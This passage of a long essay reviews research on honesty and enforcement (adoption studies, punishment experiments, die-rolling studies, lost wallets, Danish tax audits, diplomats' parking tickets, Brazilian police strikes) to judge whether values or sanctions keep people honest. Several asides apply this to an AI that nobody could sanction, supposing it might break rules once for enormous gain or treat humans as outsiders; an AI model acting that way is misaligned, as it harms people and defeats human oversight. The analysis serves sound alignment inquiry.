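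Adoption offers a separate check, because adopted children get their genes from one family and their upbringing from another. The review *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* includes a Swedish study of 18,070 adoptees. Adoptees with criminal biological relatives had about 1.5 times the usual odds of committing crimes, and those with criminal adoptive relatives had 1.3 to 1.4 times the usual odds. The biological and adoptive families therefore both matter, by similar amounts.

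Adoption studies may underestimate the home's influence, because agencies screen out most of the worst homes. In *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations*, a 2026 Swedish sibling comparison, only 5.1% of the adoptive parents had a record of violent or property crime, compared with 42.2% of the biological parents, whom the researchers had selected for their troubled histories. If nearly all adoptive homes are decent, differences between them will explain little about how children turn out, even if a decent home is essential.

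None of these methods separates upbringing from enforcement. The "shared environment" in a twin study is everything that makes siblings alike apart from their genes. It includes parents' lessons, but also a strict school and nightly police patrols. Two brothers who stay out of trouble may have learned the same values, or they may both be afraid of getting caught.

### What a correlation leaves out

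Correlations measure differences between families, whereas transmission fidelity is how close children come to what their parents taught them. So these correlations don't show that parents barely pass on their values. Suppose five parents in each of two towns score between 94 and 98 on a 100-point scale of honesty, and their children score as follows.

| Family | Parent, either town | Child, first town | Child, second town |
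|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 97 | 54 |
| 2 | 95 | 94 | 55 |
| 3 | 96 | 98 | 56 |
| 4 | 97 | 94 | 57 |
| 5 | 98 | 97 | 58 |
| Correlation with parent | | 0 | 1 |

The correlation between parents' and children's honesty does not measure whether children are as honest as their parents. Suppose every child in one town is about as honest as the parents, but the small differences between parents do not predict the small differences between children. The correlation is then zero. In a second town, every child scores exactly 40 points lower on honesty than the parent, and the correlation is perfect. An AI developer would be very pleased with the first result and alarmed by the second, despite the correlations.

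Dworazik and colleagues' data include a case like the first town. In one easy story, diverting the ball saves the children and hurts nobody. Mothers and children both clearly favoured the rescue, but the correlation between their answers was only .02 because there was almost no variation to correlate.

The twins in the 2016 German study and their parents also had broadly similar priorities. On a six-point scale, the children rated benevolence about 4.8 on average, their mothers 4.6 and their fathers 4.5. Both generations rated power lowest, at 2.4 for the children and mothers and 3.0 for the fathers. The researchers suggest that parents in general may teach children to value helping others, which a society needs, above dominating them. If nearly all parents teach this successfully, it doesn't add to the differences between families, and parental influence would be close to zero in a twin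 study's estimate.

These are self-ratings, and a child may claim to be helpful because adults like to hear it. The agreement also doesn't prove that parents taught the value. Like estimates of parental influence, genetic estimates cover only differences between people. If Yudkowsky is right that human infants are born with drives that make kindness learnable, and everyone has those drives, they would add nothing to a twin study's estimate for genes. The share attributed to parents can therefore be low even if they teach very well, and the share attributed to genes can be low even if a child's kindness depends mostly on inborn drives.

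Some researchers have tried to measure the values a whole community shares, which they call the Zeitgeist, or spirit of the age. Vedder, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Values in National and Immigrant Families*, asked adolescents and their parents in ten Western countries how far children should obey and help their families. The correlation between parent and child was around .30 both for the 1,252 immigrant pairs and for the 726 pairs from the national majority.

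The researchers then paired each adolescent with an unrelated adult and an unrelated adolescent, drawn at random from the same ethnic group or the same country. Adding these strangers' answers to the prediction of the adolescent's own answer explained only about 1% to 3% more of the differences between adolescents. The improvement came mostly from strangers in the adolescent's own ethnic group.

This method makes the shared climate look weaker than it is, because one random person represents a whole group poorly. Suppose group membership accounts for 15% of the differences in some value. Two random members of the same group would then correlate at .15, so one member's score would predict only about 2% of the differences in the other's. The method would also completely miss values that all ten countries share.

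The group averages give a better idea of how much passes on. Immigrant parents valued family obligations more than majority parents did, by 1.28 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of scores). Among their children the gap was 1.01, so nearly four fifths of the difference between the groups remained, even though individual parents' values predicted their own children's values poorly. But adolescents who had spent more of their lives in the new country valued the obligations less, and in both groups adolescents valued them less than their parents did.

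Children can thus absorb their community's values quite faithfully while resembling their own parents only moderately. But the community that teaches a value also watches whether people live up to it. An aunt who praises a dutiful niece and gossips about a selfish one is both teaching and enforcing, and researchers cannot tell from a questionnaire which has the greater effect.

### Many people offend, but few do so persistently

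Behaviour is a harder test of values than a questionnaire. The Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development has followed 411 London boys since 1961, when they were about eight. *Interactions Between Child-Rearing and Other Risk Factors in Predicting Delinquency* reports that courts convicted 105 of 408 of them (25.7%) of offences committed before they turned 18. The count excludes nearly all motoring offences and covers mainly burglary, theft, violence, vandalism, fraud and drug use. By age 50, about 40% of the men had a conviction.

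The men themselves reported many offences that the courts missed. *Childhood Predictors and Adult Life Success of Adolescent Delinquency Abstainers* describes how interviewers gave the boys cards naming offences, such as shoplifting or stealing from slot machines, and asked them to sort the cards by whether they had ever committed each one. Over the years, more than nine in ten admitted at least one offence. *Contemporary Developments in the Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development* (Jolliffe, Gaffney and colleagues, 2025) reports that a surprisingly high proportion of the men interviewed at about 70 still admitted to one.

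Serious and repeated offending was much rarer. About 7% of the men, fewer than thirty people, accounted for roughly half of all convictions. The Dunedin Study, which has followed about a thousand people born in one New Zealand city in 1972 and 1973, found a similar pattern. *Genetics and Crime* describes how its researchers searched police records for convictions from age 14. By age 38, about a fifth of the group accounted for about four fifths of the convictions.

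How often upbringing fails therefore depends on what counts as failure. If shoplifting one chocolate bar counts, upbringing failed for nearly every boy in the Cambridge Study, but if only a long criminal career counts, it failed for about one in fourteen. Neither figure measures the share of people who lack an internalised norm, because a boy who steals once on a dare may feel awful about it, and a man who has never broken the law may have obeyed it only because he has a lot to lose.

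This pattern fits the mild version of premise 2, in which upbringing works for most people and enforcement deals with the rest. When a few people do much of the harm, a society can reduce it considerably by watching or imprisoning those few, and can usually leave the others' small lapses to parents and shopkeepers. But the pattern is also consistent with the strong version, because enforcement might be keeping most boys' offences few and small.

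Conviction records may exaggerate how concentrated crime is, because police know their regular suspects and may catch them more easily than a first-time thief. A conviction could also make someone offend more, for instance by costing him his job. *Labeling and intergenerational transmission of crime* (Besemer, Farrington and Bijleveld, 2017) found that Cambridge Study men convicted between 19 and 26 reported more offending between 27 and 32, even after allowing for what they had admitted to at 15 to 18. Conviction may not have been the cause, since a man whose offending grew worse in his early twenties would be more likely both to be convicted and to keep offending. Still, the finding gives little support to the idea that courts usually correct what parents failed to teach.

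### Could such rare punishment keep people honest?

Most crimes go unpunished. In the United States in 2023, victims reported about 30% of property crimes to the police, according to the national survey of crime victims. The police solved about 14% of the property crimes known to them, usually by arresting and charging someone, according to the FBI. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate that 4% of property crimes lead to an arrest, though the two sources do not cover exactly the same crimes. Fewer lead to a conviction. In England and Wales in recent years, police have charged a suspect in well under a tenth of the crimes they record.

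By Becker's condition, a 4% risk of arrest should deter someone from stealing a $200 bicycle only if the consequences of arrest are worse than losing $5,000. A fine for a first offence might be far smaller. Judged by legal penalties alone, many ordinary thefts look profitable, yet most people pass unlocked bicycles every week and don't take them. The police and courts punish too few thieves for legal punishment alone to explain this.

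Most crimes go unpunished, which is a problem for deterrence. A low number of punishments alone would not be evidence against it, since a perfect threat never has to be carried out. Defenders of the strong version can still give several reasons why the expected penalty might be large enough to deter people.

The risk of arrest adds up over a criminal career. Someone who steals five times at a 4% risk each time has about an 18% chance of at least one arrest, while someone who steals fifty times has about an 87% chance. This would help explain why nearly all the Cambridge men admitted an offence but fewer than half had a conviction, and why persistent offenders account for so much of the records. The cumulative risk gives a person good reason not to become a professional thief, but much less reason to pass up one safe opportunity. An agent that needed to break the rules only once, for an enormous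 gain, would face only the risk of that single act.

Arrest rates also describe only the crimes that people chose to commit. If half of a hundred chances to steal carry a 60% risk of arrest and the other half carry a 4% risk, and thieves take only the safer half, the police will solve 4% of thefts even though the average risk across all hundred was 32%. The riskier chances never enter the statistics because the risk deterred thieves. Serious crimes are also riskier than thefts, and American police solve more than half of the murders they know about. The official figures may therefore greatly understate the risks that would-be offenders see. But most people decline even the safer chances to steal, perhaps because they overestimate the risk or because they don't want to steal.

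The most important penalties may come from outside the courts. A cashier who takes $20 from the till could lose a job that pays $40,000 a year. Even if the manager has only a 4% chance of noticing, and the cashier would need a year to find similar work, the expected loss is $1,600, or eighty times the gain. Becker's condition holds easily, even without the police. Conviction rates are strong evidence against the idea that law alone keeps people honest, but they are little evidence about the penalties imposed by employers, friends and relatives, who often know a person far better than the police do. These informal penalties are large because the cashier needs wages and a good name. Someone who needed neither would face only the 4% chance of arrest.

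## Laboratory and field experiments with punishment and without it

The cashier's manager, friends and relatives never all stop watching, so nobody can tell from ordinary life what the cashier would do without them. Economists can come closer to finding out in a laboratory, where they bring strangers together, hide everyone's identity, and let the players punish one another in some rounds but not in others. The standard test is the public goods game, in which each player earns the most by contributing nothing while the others contribute.

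### One round of the game in numbers

The economists Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens, worth real money. Each student chose how many tokens to put into a common project and kept the rest. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four students, including those who contributed nothing. Contributing a token therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.4 to the contributor.

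If all four contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If Anna keeps her 20 tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs, the project holds 60 tokens and pays everyone 24, so the others end with 24 and Anna with 44. Anna earns more by keeping her tokens whatever the others do, but if all four reason this way, each ends up with 20 instead of 32.

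In the punishment rounds, Fehr and Gächter added a second stage in which players saw what each of the others had contributed, but not their names, and could pay to give them punishment points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost 1 token, two cost 2, and the price then rose faster, to 30 tokens for ten. If each of the three contributors gives Anna two points, each pays 2 tokens and ends with 22. Anna loses 60% of her 44 tokens and keeps 17.6, less than the 32 she would have earned by contributing.

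This punishment cuts the group's total earnings from 116 tokens to 83.6, barely more than the 80 it would have had if nobody had contributed. If Anna contributes fully from then on, the group earns 128 a round instead of 116, so it needs three rounds to make up the loss.

A player who cared only about money would never punish in the last round, or in any round with people they would not meet again, because any benefit would go to somebody else. Selfish players who expected this would ignore the threat of punishment and contribute nothing. Fehr and Gächter's 112 students behaved very differently. They played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and some played the punishment rounds first while others played them second. The table shows their average contributions out of 20 tokens.

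| Groups | No punishment, all rounds | Punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same four players throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round without punishment, 75% of the players in changing groups and 53% of those in fixed groups contributed nothing. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the players in fixed groups contributed everything they had.

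Players mostly punished people who gave less than the rest of the group. In fixed groups, someone who fell at least 14 tokens short of the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which removed about two thirds of their earnings for the round. Players who were punished after holding tokens back gave more in the next round 89% of the time in fixed groups and 78% of the time in changing ones. In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that could not. By the tenth round, they earned about 20% more if the group was fixed and 10% more if it changed.

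When Fehr and Gächter removed punishment after ten rounds, contributions dropped immediately, and in the groups whose membership changed they kept falling until they were slightly below 2 tokens. Punishment seems to have deterred these students from selfishness without teaching them to contribute for its own sake. Childhood lasts much longer than ten rounds, though, so punishment may still teach this to children.

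Players in the changing groups had a tiny chance of meeting again, which might have given them a selfish reason to punish. Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two more sessions, with six rounds per condition, in which no two players met twice. The results were much the same. They used a similar design in a larger experiment published in 2002. Sigmund (2007) points out that a punisher in that experiment could reform a free rider (someone who lives off others' contributions), but only strangers would benefit. People still pay to punish often enough to make the threat credible.

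### Why contributions fall without punishment

Most players ended up giving nothing once punishment was gone, which seems to favour the strong version of premise 2, in which enforcement keeps the typical person honest. But Fehr and Gächter cite a review of twelve earlier experiments without punishment, in which players contributed 40% to 60% of their tokens in the first round, and only by the last round did 73% of the 1,042 players contribute nothing. People who cared only about money would have given nothing from the beginning, unless they had misunderstood the game.

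Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to what they call imperfect conditional cooperation. Many people will contribute if others do, but want to contribute a little less than the others. Suppose everyone gives 10 tokens in the first round and 90% of the previous round's average in each later round. By the tenth round they are giving 3.9 tokens each, although no one set out to exploit the others.

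True free riders speed up the decline. *The nature of human altruism* (2003), a review of such experiments, reports that a few egoists can lead many altruists to stop cooperating, while in other conditions a minority of altruists can make a selfish majority cooperate. In the basic game, a contributor can penalise a free rider only by ceasing to contribute, which also hurts the other contributors.

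The share of willing contributors therefore depends on what the other players have just done, unlike the fixed share of honest customers, $p$, in the formula for the village shop. As Hart's account predicts, some of those who stop contributing may have decent values and be tired of paying for everyone else.

### Players who punish the generous

Most of the early experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. They used the same group size and payoffs as Fehr and Gächter, with fixed groups and ten rounds in each condition. Punishment was simpler, since each token a player spent on it took three tokens from the target.

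In every city, some players punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in Muscat and Athens players spent about as much on punishing generous players as on punishing free riders. The average contributions, again out of 20 tokens, show how much antisocial punishment mattered.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
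|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them. In the other five, it made no statistically significant difference. The more antisocial punishment a city's students used, the less they contributed when punishment was possible (a rank correlation of −.90). Without punishment, students in Muscat gave about twice as much as students in Melbourne, so the Melbourne students differed in how they used punishment and were not simply more cooperative.

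Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Free riders could guess that the high contributors had punished them, and across the whole sample players punished contributors more after being punished in the previous round. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where survey respondents were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. A few dozen middle-class students cannot represent a country, and Boston and Athens differ in many other ways. Still, the results count against the simple view that enforcement makes up for bad upbringing. Informal punishment supports cooperation only if enough of the punishers have learned to want people to cooperate.

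Players can also learn how to punish from those who came before them. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had successive groups of ten undergraduates play for ten rounds each. Punishment was more effective when more players chose to punish a free rider. In one experiment, the researchers read each group's written advice aloud to the next group, and successive groups became better at punishing free riders together. A society that passes on its values badly may therefore also pass on this kind of enforcement badly.

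Even where players punish the right people, the group may end up poorer. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 360 versions of the game on 7,100 people recruited online. It varied 14 features at once, including the size of the group, the number of rounds, the price of punishment and whether players could chat. Each version with punishment was matched with an otherwise identical one without it. In the first wave of games, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, and in the second from 74% to 82%.

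Earnings, by contrast, generally fell with punishment. Alsobay and colleagues scored each group on a scale where 0 is what it would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everyone contributed everything. Punishment lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, although chance could explain the second drop. The effect varied widely between versions of the game. In one version from the second wave, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it rose from 0.63 to 0.81. The best single predictor of punishment's effect was whether players could talk to one another.

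In the 2025 games, players who could not punish contributed about three quarters of their money, whereas the students in Fehr and Gächter's experiments gave between a fifth and two fifths. Some of the 2025 games let players chat, and some started with everyone's money already in the common fund, so players had to withdraw it to keep it. People may therefore need less punishment than the earlier experiments suggested. But some games also let players reward one another, and a player who hopes for a reward still has a selfish reason to contribute.

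### Lying about the roll of a die

In a public goods game, an honest contributor can lose money to a dishonest one. Another kind of experiment removes this complication. A person rolls a die or tosses a coin in private, reports the result, and receives more money for a higher report. Nobody else sees the result, so no one can prove that any single report is false. But a fair die shows six about one time in six, so if half of a large group report a six, many of them are lying.

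*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 such studies, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. Reports were scored on a scale where 0 is the average for a completely honest group and 1 means that everyone claims the highest payment. The average was 0.234, so people passed up about three quarters of the possible gain from lying. With a die that pays $1 for a one and $6 for a six, an honest group would average $3.50 a person, a group in which everyone claimed a six would average $6, and a group at 0.234 would average about $4.09.

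For a coin toss, the same score would mean that 62% of people reported the winning side. If no one who won claimed to have lost, about 23% of the losers must have lied. This is close to the test the shopkeeper needed, where the camera is gone and the cash box is open. In the shop formula, $d$ is about one and $1 - p$ is about 23%, which suggests that roughly three quarters of people have internalised a norm against lying for small sums.

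However, the formula sorts people into honest and dishonest, and many are in between. In die-rolling studies, people report a five more often than chance would predict, so some of them must be lying without claiming the full amount. According to Abeler and colleagues' website about their data, fewer than one in twenty people who report a long series of coin tosses claim to have won every time. Most tell the truth or report slightly more wins than they probably had.

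Some of this restraint comes from wanting to seem honest. In new experiments with more than 1,600 people, Abeler and colleagues asked participants to draw from an urn and varied the share of winning draws. When that share rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lost but claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points, presumably because the claim had become less suspicious. People also lied less when a computer recorded the true result, even though the researchers had tried to reassure them that lying would bring no penalty. Abeler and colleagues tested many explanations, and only those that combined a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest fitted all the results.

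These experiments are less free of enforcement than they appear, because people also want to seem honest. They may fear a stranger's low opinion because it can harm them in ordinary life, and the fear may persist in a laboratory, where that opinion has no consequences. An agent that did not care what people thought of it would have only the wish to be honest, and the average alone is not enough to tell how much of the headline figure comes from that wish.

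Behaviour also depends on the task, so no single percentage can describe how honest people are. *The truth about lies* (2019), a second large analysis, combined 565 experiments with 44,050 choices and included games in which one player could deceive another. In its summary, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development stresses that dishonesty depends on the temptation people face as well as on who they are.

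Countries differ, but less than their crime or corruption figures might suggest. On Abeler and colleagues' scale, the most dishonest country averages around 0.5, so even there people forgo about half of what they could gain by lying. In *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies*, Gächter and Schulz (2016) gave the die task to 2,568 students in 23 countries. Each student rolled twice in a closed booth and reported the first roll. The researchers compared the reports with a 2003 index of rule-breaking in each country, based partly on corruption and tax evasion. The students were too young in 2003 to have affected the index. Students from countries with less rule-breaking were more honest.

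This pattern has at least two explanations. Children who grow up where officials take bribes may learn that honesty is foolish. In that case, good enforcement helps to transmit good values. Alternatively, honest communities may find it easier to build honest institutions. Gächter and Schulz think institutions and values probably shape each other. If so, the mild and strong versions of premise 2 are hard to tell apart over a lifetime, because people's honesty in a private booth may depend on the enforcement they grew up with.

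### Lost wallets and tax returns

In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested people who, unlike laboratory participants, did not know they were in a study. Their assistants handed in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets at hotels, banks, museums, post offices and other public places in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, the assistant told an employee that they had found the wallet in the street and were in a hurry, then left. The wallets were transparent card cases containing a grocery list, usually a key, and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also contained the local equivalent of about $13.

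Employees contacted the owner about 40% of the time when the wallet held no money and 51% of the time when it did. In 38 of the 40 countries, the rate was higher with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the rate rose from 46% without money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with a larger sum of about $94. Employees were also more likely to contact the owner when the wallet contained a key, which was valuable only to the owner. Cohn and colleagues concluded that people care about the owner and do not want to see themselves as thieves. Keeping a larger sum feels more like theft, so the aversion $c$ in the expanded Becker condition can grow with the gain $g$, at least up to $94.

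The share of employees who emailed the owner of a wallet with money ranged from about one in five in China to about four in five in Denmark and Switzerland. But an employee who never writes may be lazy rather than dishonest, especially if the wallet is empty. Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, repeated the experiment in China and also checked whether employees had kept the wallets safe. Few had emailed, as before, but many more had looked after the wallet until someone came for it.

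The employees also faced some risk of sanctions, since the assistant could have come back or complained to a manager. Cohn and colleagues found no sign that cameras or the presence of coworkers explained the results, but the employees, unlike Gyges with his ring, could still have been caught and lost their jobs.

Tax returns involve more money and give people more practice at deciding how honest to be. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority on an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. Danish employers and banks report most income directly to the state, so a worker who leaves out part of a salary will almost certainly get caught. Other income, such as earnings from self-employment, appears only on the taxpayer's return.

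The auditors found that people had failed to declare about 0.3% of the income that others, such as employers and banks, reported, and about 40% of the income that no one else reported. Overall evasion was only a little over 2% because others reported around 95% of all income, so the low overall rate does not show that Danes are exceptionally honest. Even people with a lot of income that no one else reported evaded very little on the rest, so the difference does not come simply from salaried workers being more honest than the self-employed.

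Kleven and colleagues also tested whether the threat of an audit mattered and found, as Becker would predict, that it did. People who had been audited declared more self-reported income the following year. Letters telling taxpayers that they had a 50% or 100% chance of an audit also led them to declare more, and the 100% letters had the larger effect.

The Danish experiment is good evidence for the strong version of premise 2 in the case of taxes, because Danes have a reputation for honesty and did well in the wallet experiment. It does not show that 40% of them are cheats, since a few people hiding everything could produce the same total as many people hiding a little. The true figure without any enforcement could also be higher, because audits miss some evasion and people who hide income that no one else reports still risk being caught. But taxpayers who declared income that no one else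 reported gave up money they had a good chance of keeping.

### Larger temptations and longer exemptions

These experiments suggest that both versions of premise 2 are right about some kinds of conduct. Most people will not lie to a stranger about a coin toss for profit, even in private, but most will stop contributing to a common fund within ten rounds if others take advantage of them. An agent that no one could punish would have little reason to fear exploitation, so the second result may make it look worse than it would be. Its restraint would have to resemble that of people who report the coin toss honestly when no one can check.

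Participants usually stood to gain a few dollars. The largest gain in Abeler and colleagues' data was about $50, and payment size made almost no difference up to that amount. Depending on the method, each extra dollar moved the average report by between −0.005 and +0.003 on the honesty scale. Extrapolating these estimates to $1,000 would change the score by between −5 and +3, which is impossible on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. We can conclude from the data that $50 tempts people about as little as $5 does, but not how many would lie for a fortune or to gain control of a government.

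Outside the experiments, participants also faced employers, neighbours and police who could punish dishonesty. Someone who has found that honesty usually benefits them may be honest out of habit, without considering each time whether they could be caught. Two hours in a laboratory is too short to weaken such a habit. A better test would follow people who knew they could break a rule for months or years without being punished, such as diplomats in New York when they could ignore parking fines.

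## Natural experiments in which enforcement was removed or introduced

Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking fines because diplomatic immunity protected them from punishment. Police still ticketed their cars, and the city recorded every unpaid ticket. Economists could later use these records to see how people from all over the world behaved in the same city, over several years, with almost no legal penalty for a minor offence.

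### Diplomats and parking tickets

Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, analysed these records for 149 countries, which had about 1,700 diplomats in the city at the start of the period. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid and owed over $18 million. Of these tickets, 43% were for stopping in a loading zone, which usually meant someone else's driveway or the entrance to a business, and another 7% were for parking in front of a fire hydrant.

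In Becker's model, a penalty of zero deters nobody, so diplomats who had no personal aversion to parking illegally should have done it whenever it was convenient. The table gives the average number of unpaid tickets per diplomat per year for a few countries, before and after the city began enforcing the rules in November 2002.

| Country | Diplomats in 1998 | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
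|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 9 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 24 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 6 | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 25 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 16 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 52 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Japan | 47 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| Norway | 12 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Kuwait's diplomats averaged about one unpaid ticket each per working day. For 22 countries the average rounds to zero, and for about half of all countries it was below eight a year. Turkey and Oman are among the 22 only because their diplomats paid the fines when they parked illegally. Paying a fine that nobody can collect may be better evidence of an internalised norm than never getting a ticket, though the diplomats may also have paid because their ambassador insisted on it.

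Diplomats from countries rated more corrupt, mainly by experts and investors, left more tickets unpaid. Fisman and Miguel estimated that moving from Nigeria's corruption score to Norway's cuts the expected number of tickets by about 80%. The pattern has many exceptions. Kuwait was rated less corrupt than average but had the worst record, while Colombia and Ecuador were rated more corrupt than average but had no unpaid tickets. The simple correlation between corruption score and tickets per diplomat was only about 0.18. *Narrow Replication of Fisman and Miguel's (2007a) 'Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement'* (Albergaria and Fávero, 2017) confirmed the original results but argued that the countries with no tickets may need a separate explanation. A small mission, for example, may manage with the two legal spaces the UN gives each country.

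Fisman and Miguel tested several other explanations. Differences in national income did not account for the pattern, so it is unlikely that rich countries rented more parking spaces. The link with corruption also appeared in tickets issued more than five blocks from the UN between ten at night and six in the morning, so officials rushing to meetings did not explain it either.

Diplomats might also have feared punishment at home. But a search of 504 European news outlets found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking violations, and almost none concerned diplomats from the outlet's own country. Diplomats who got tickets early in their posting did not leave New York any sooner than others. A former city commissioner who had dealt with the missions in the 1980s recalled that they rarely, if ever, punished anyone over parking. Fisman and Miguel acknowledge that none of this rules out sanctions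 at home, and diplomats may also have cared what their colleagues thought.

If the diplomats were mostly following habits from home, their behaviour is good evidence of value transmission, because the habits survived a move abroad and the loss of legal penalties. But their teachers would not always have endorsed what they learned. A child who is told that rules matter but sees every official ignore them may grow up to ignore them too, having learned accurately from what adults do. An AI trained on records of human conduct could likewise learn to follow what people do rather than what they say is right.

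In October 2002, the US State Department allowed New York City to take the diplomatic plates off any car with three or more unpaid tickets. Unpaid tickets fell by about 98%, from roughly 29,000 a year to fewer than 600. Estimates that include paid tickets still imply a fall of about 97%, so most diplomats did not simply keep parking illegally and start paying the fines.

Fisman and Miguel concluded that enforcement had a larger effect than differences in norms between countries. By their estimates, going from Nigeria's corruption score to Norway's divides the expected number of tickets by five, while enforcement divides it by about eighty. At least for parking, this comparison favours the strong version of premise 2, in which enforcement keeps the typical person following the rules. Norwegian diplomats had no unpaid tickets before enforcement, so it could not improve their record, but diplomats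 from most countries had many.

The earlier example of a million people assumed that enforcement stops 90% of the damage, whereas the measured fall here was 98%. At that rate, an agent that nobody could sanction would have to be fifty times as reliable as the average diplomat to do as little harm as diplomats did under enforcement. But almost all the fines were $55, and many people who would never steal a car are willing to park illegally. The factor of fifty might be much smaller for offences that people consider serious.

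### How restraint changed over time

Byrnes thought the unguarded village shop might succeed in its first week but fail by the end of the year. Fisman and Miguel could test a similar possibility because they matched many tickets to individual diplomats and knew roughly when those diplomats had arrived. Unpaid tickets rose with time in New York. The article reports an increase of 8.4% for each additional month, which would more than double a diplomat's tickets within a year. However, its results table labels the variable as the logarithm of months, which would mean tickets rose only about 6% each time the length of stay doubled.

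Tickets rose proportionally faster among diplomats from less corrupt countries. The estimates imply that the rate of increase was more than twice as high for a country with Norway's corruption score as for one with Nigeria's. But these diplomats started from a very low level. Finland's averaged about 0.1 unpaid tickets a year, and tripling that would have brought them to only 0.3, compared with 141 for Egypt's. *Cultures of Corruption* (Fisman and Miguel, 2006), an earlier version of the study, also reported that the differences between countries persisted over time.

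The increase has two possible explanations, and both count against the optimistic view. New arrivals may have been unsure whether immunity covered parking and become bolder as they got away with it, in which case some of their early good conduct came from fear of a penalty that did not exist. Or they may have arrived with a real reluctance to block other people's driveways and lost it as they watched colleagues do so every day, in which case an internalised norm weakened without enforcement to support it. Among diplomats from less corrupt countries, almost all of the increase came before the city began to enforce the rules, which fits either explanation.

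The finding about less corrupt countries is less secure than the general rise. When Fisman and Miguel used a simpler model that compared each diplomat with their own earlier record, the difference between countries was no longer statistically significant. Diplomats who stay in a post for years may also differ from those who soon leave, which could produce some of the pattern even if no one's norms changed.

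Feelings toward the host country may also have mattered. Other things being equal, diplomats from countries that received American economic aid had roughly half as many unpaid tickets as others. The 2006 version also found more tickets among officials from countries with a lower opinion of the United States, but that result did not hold up reliably in the 2007 model. If feelings did matter, how well people treat strangers without enforcement depends partly on whether they like them. That would give some support to the worry that an AI could learn human morality and still treat humans as outsiders.

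### Police strikes in Brazil

Illegal parking is only a mild temptation. Police strikes remove enforcement against the most serious crimes. Brazil has had many such strikes, even though its constitution forbids the military police to strike. The military police are the uniformed officers who patrol the streets, while a separate civil police investigates crimes.

Police in Ceará, a state of nearly 9 million people in north-eastern Brazil, went on strike from 19 February until 2 March 2020 after rejecting a pay offer. Police associations said that around 65% of officers on patrol took part. The federal government sent up to 2,500 soldiers. *What happens when the police go on strike?* (Aziani, 2022) estimates that police presence fell by about half overall.

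There were 72 homicides in the week before the strike, 201 in its first week, 137 in its second and 72 in the week after. Aziani used five years of weekly figures to forecast homicides without a strike. Actual homicides were 110% to 250% higher, depending on the week and the method. The main forecast was about 133 homicides over the two weeks, so roughly 205 more people were killed than would have been without the strike. The strike does not seem merely to have brought forward murders that would have happened in March, because homicides over the next few weeks were at or slightly above the expected level. The pandemic cannot explain the rise, because the first case of COVID-19 in Ceará came two weeks after the strike ended.

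Aziani noted that fewer patrols could instead have meant fewer deaths, because Brazilian police kill many people and criminals often kill police.

Three years earlier, a strike in the state of Espírito Santo had led to similar violence. According to World Politics Review's *Brazil's Police Strike Crisis Highlights Security Reform Failures* (2017), police reported 143 killings over ten days. *Quando a polícia sai de cena* (Bachett, 2019), a review of research on police strikes, gives an official count of 224 homicides between 4 and 25 February, about ten a day, compared with 97 in January, about three a day. People looted or vandalised at least 300 shops.

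These were unusually violent strikes. In *Police and Crime*, Cardoso and Resende (2018) compared homicide rates across 3,597 Brazilian municipalities and found that 13 police strikes between 2010 and 2014 raised them by an average of 16%. Because the figures were monthly and most of the strikes lasted less than a week, homicides probably rose much more during the strikes themselves. If a six-day strike raises a month's total by 16%, and all the extra deaths fall within those six days, homicides on those days are 80% above normal. But Cardoso and Resende included only strikes that had caused enough disturbance to make the news or bring in federal forces, and including quieter strikes would have lowered the average.

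Mancha (2022), in *When the State steps down*, avoided both problems by using daily records and a labour institute's list of strikes. Across 29 military police strikes since 2000, homicides were 45% above the average. Mancha found no clear effect from 194 strikes by the civil police, so losing detectives for a few days seems to matter much less than losing patrols.

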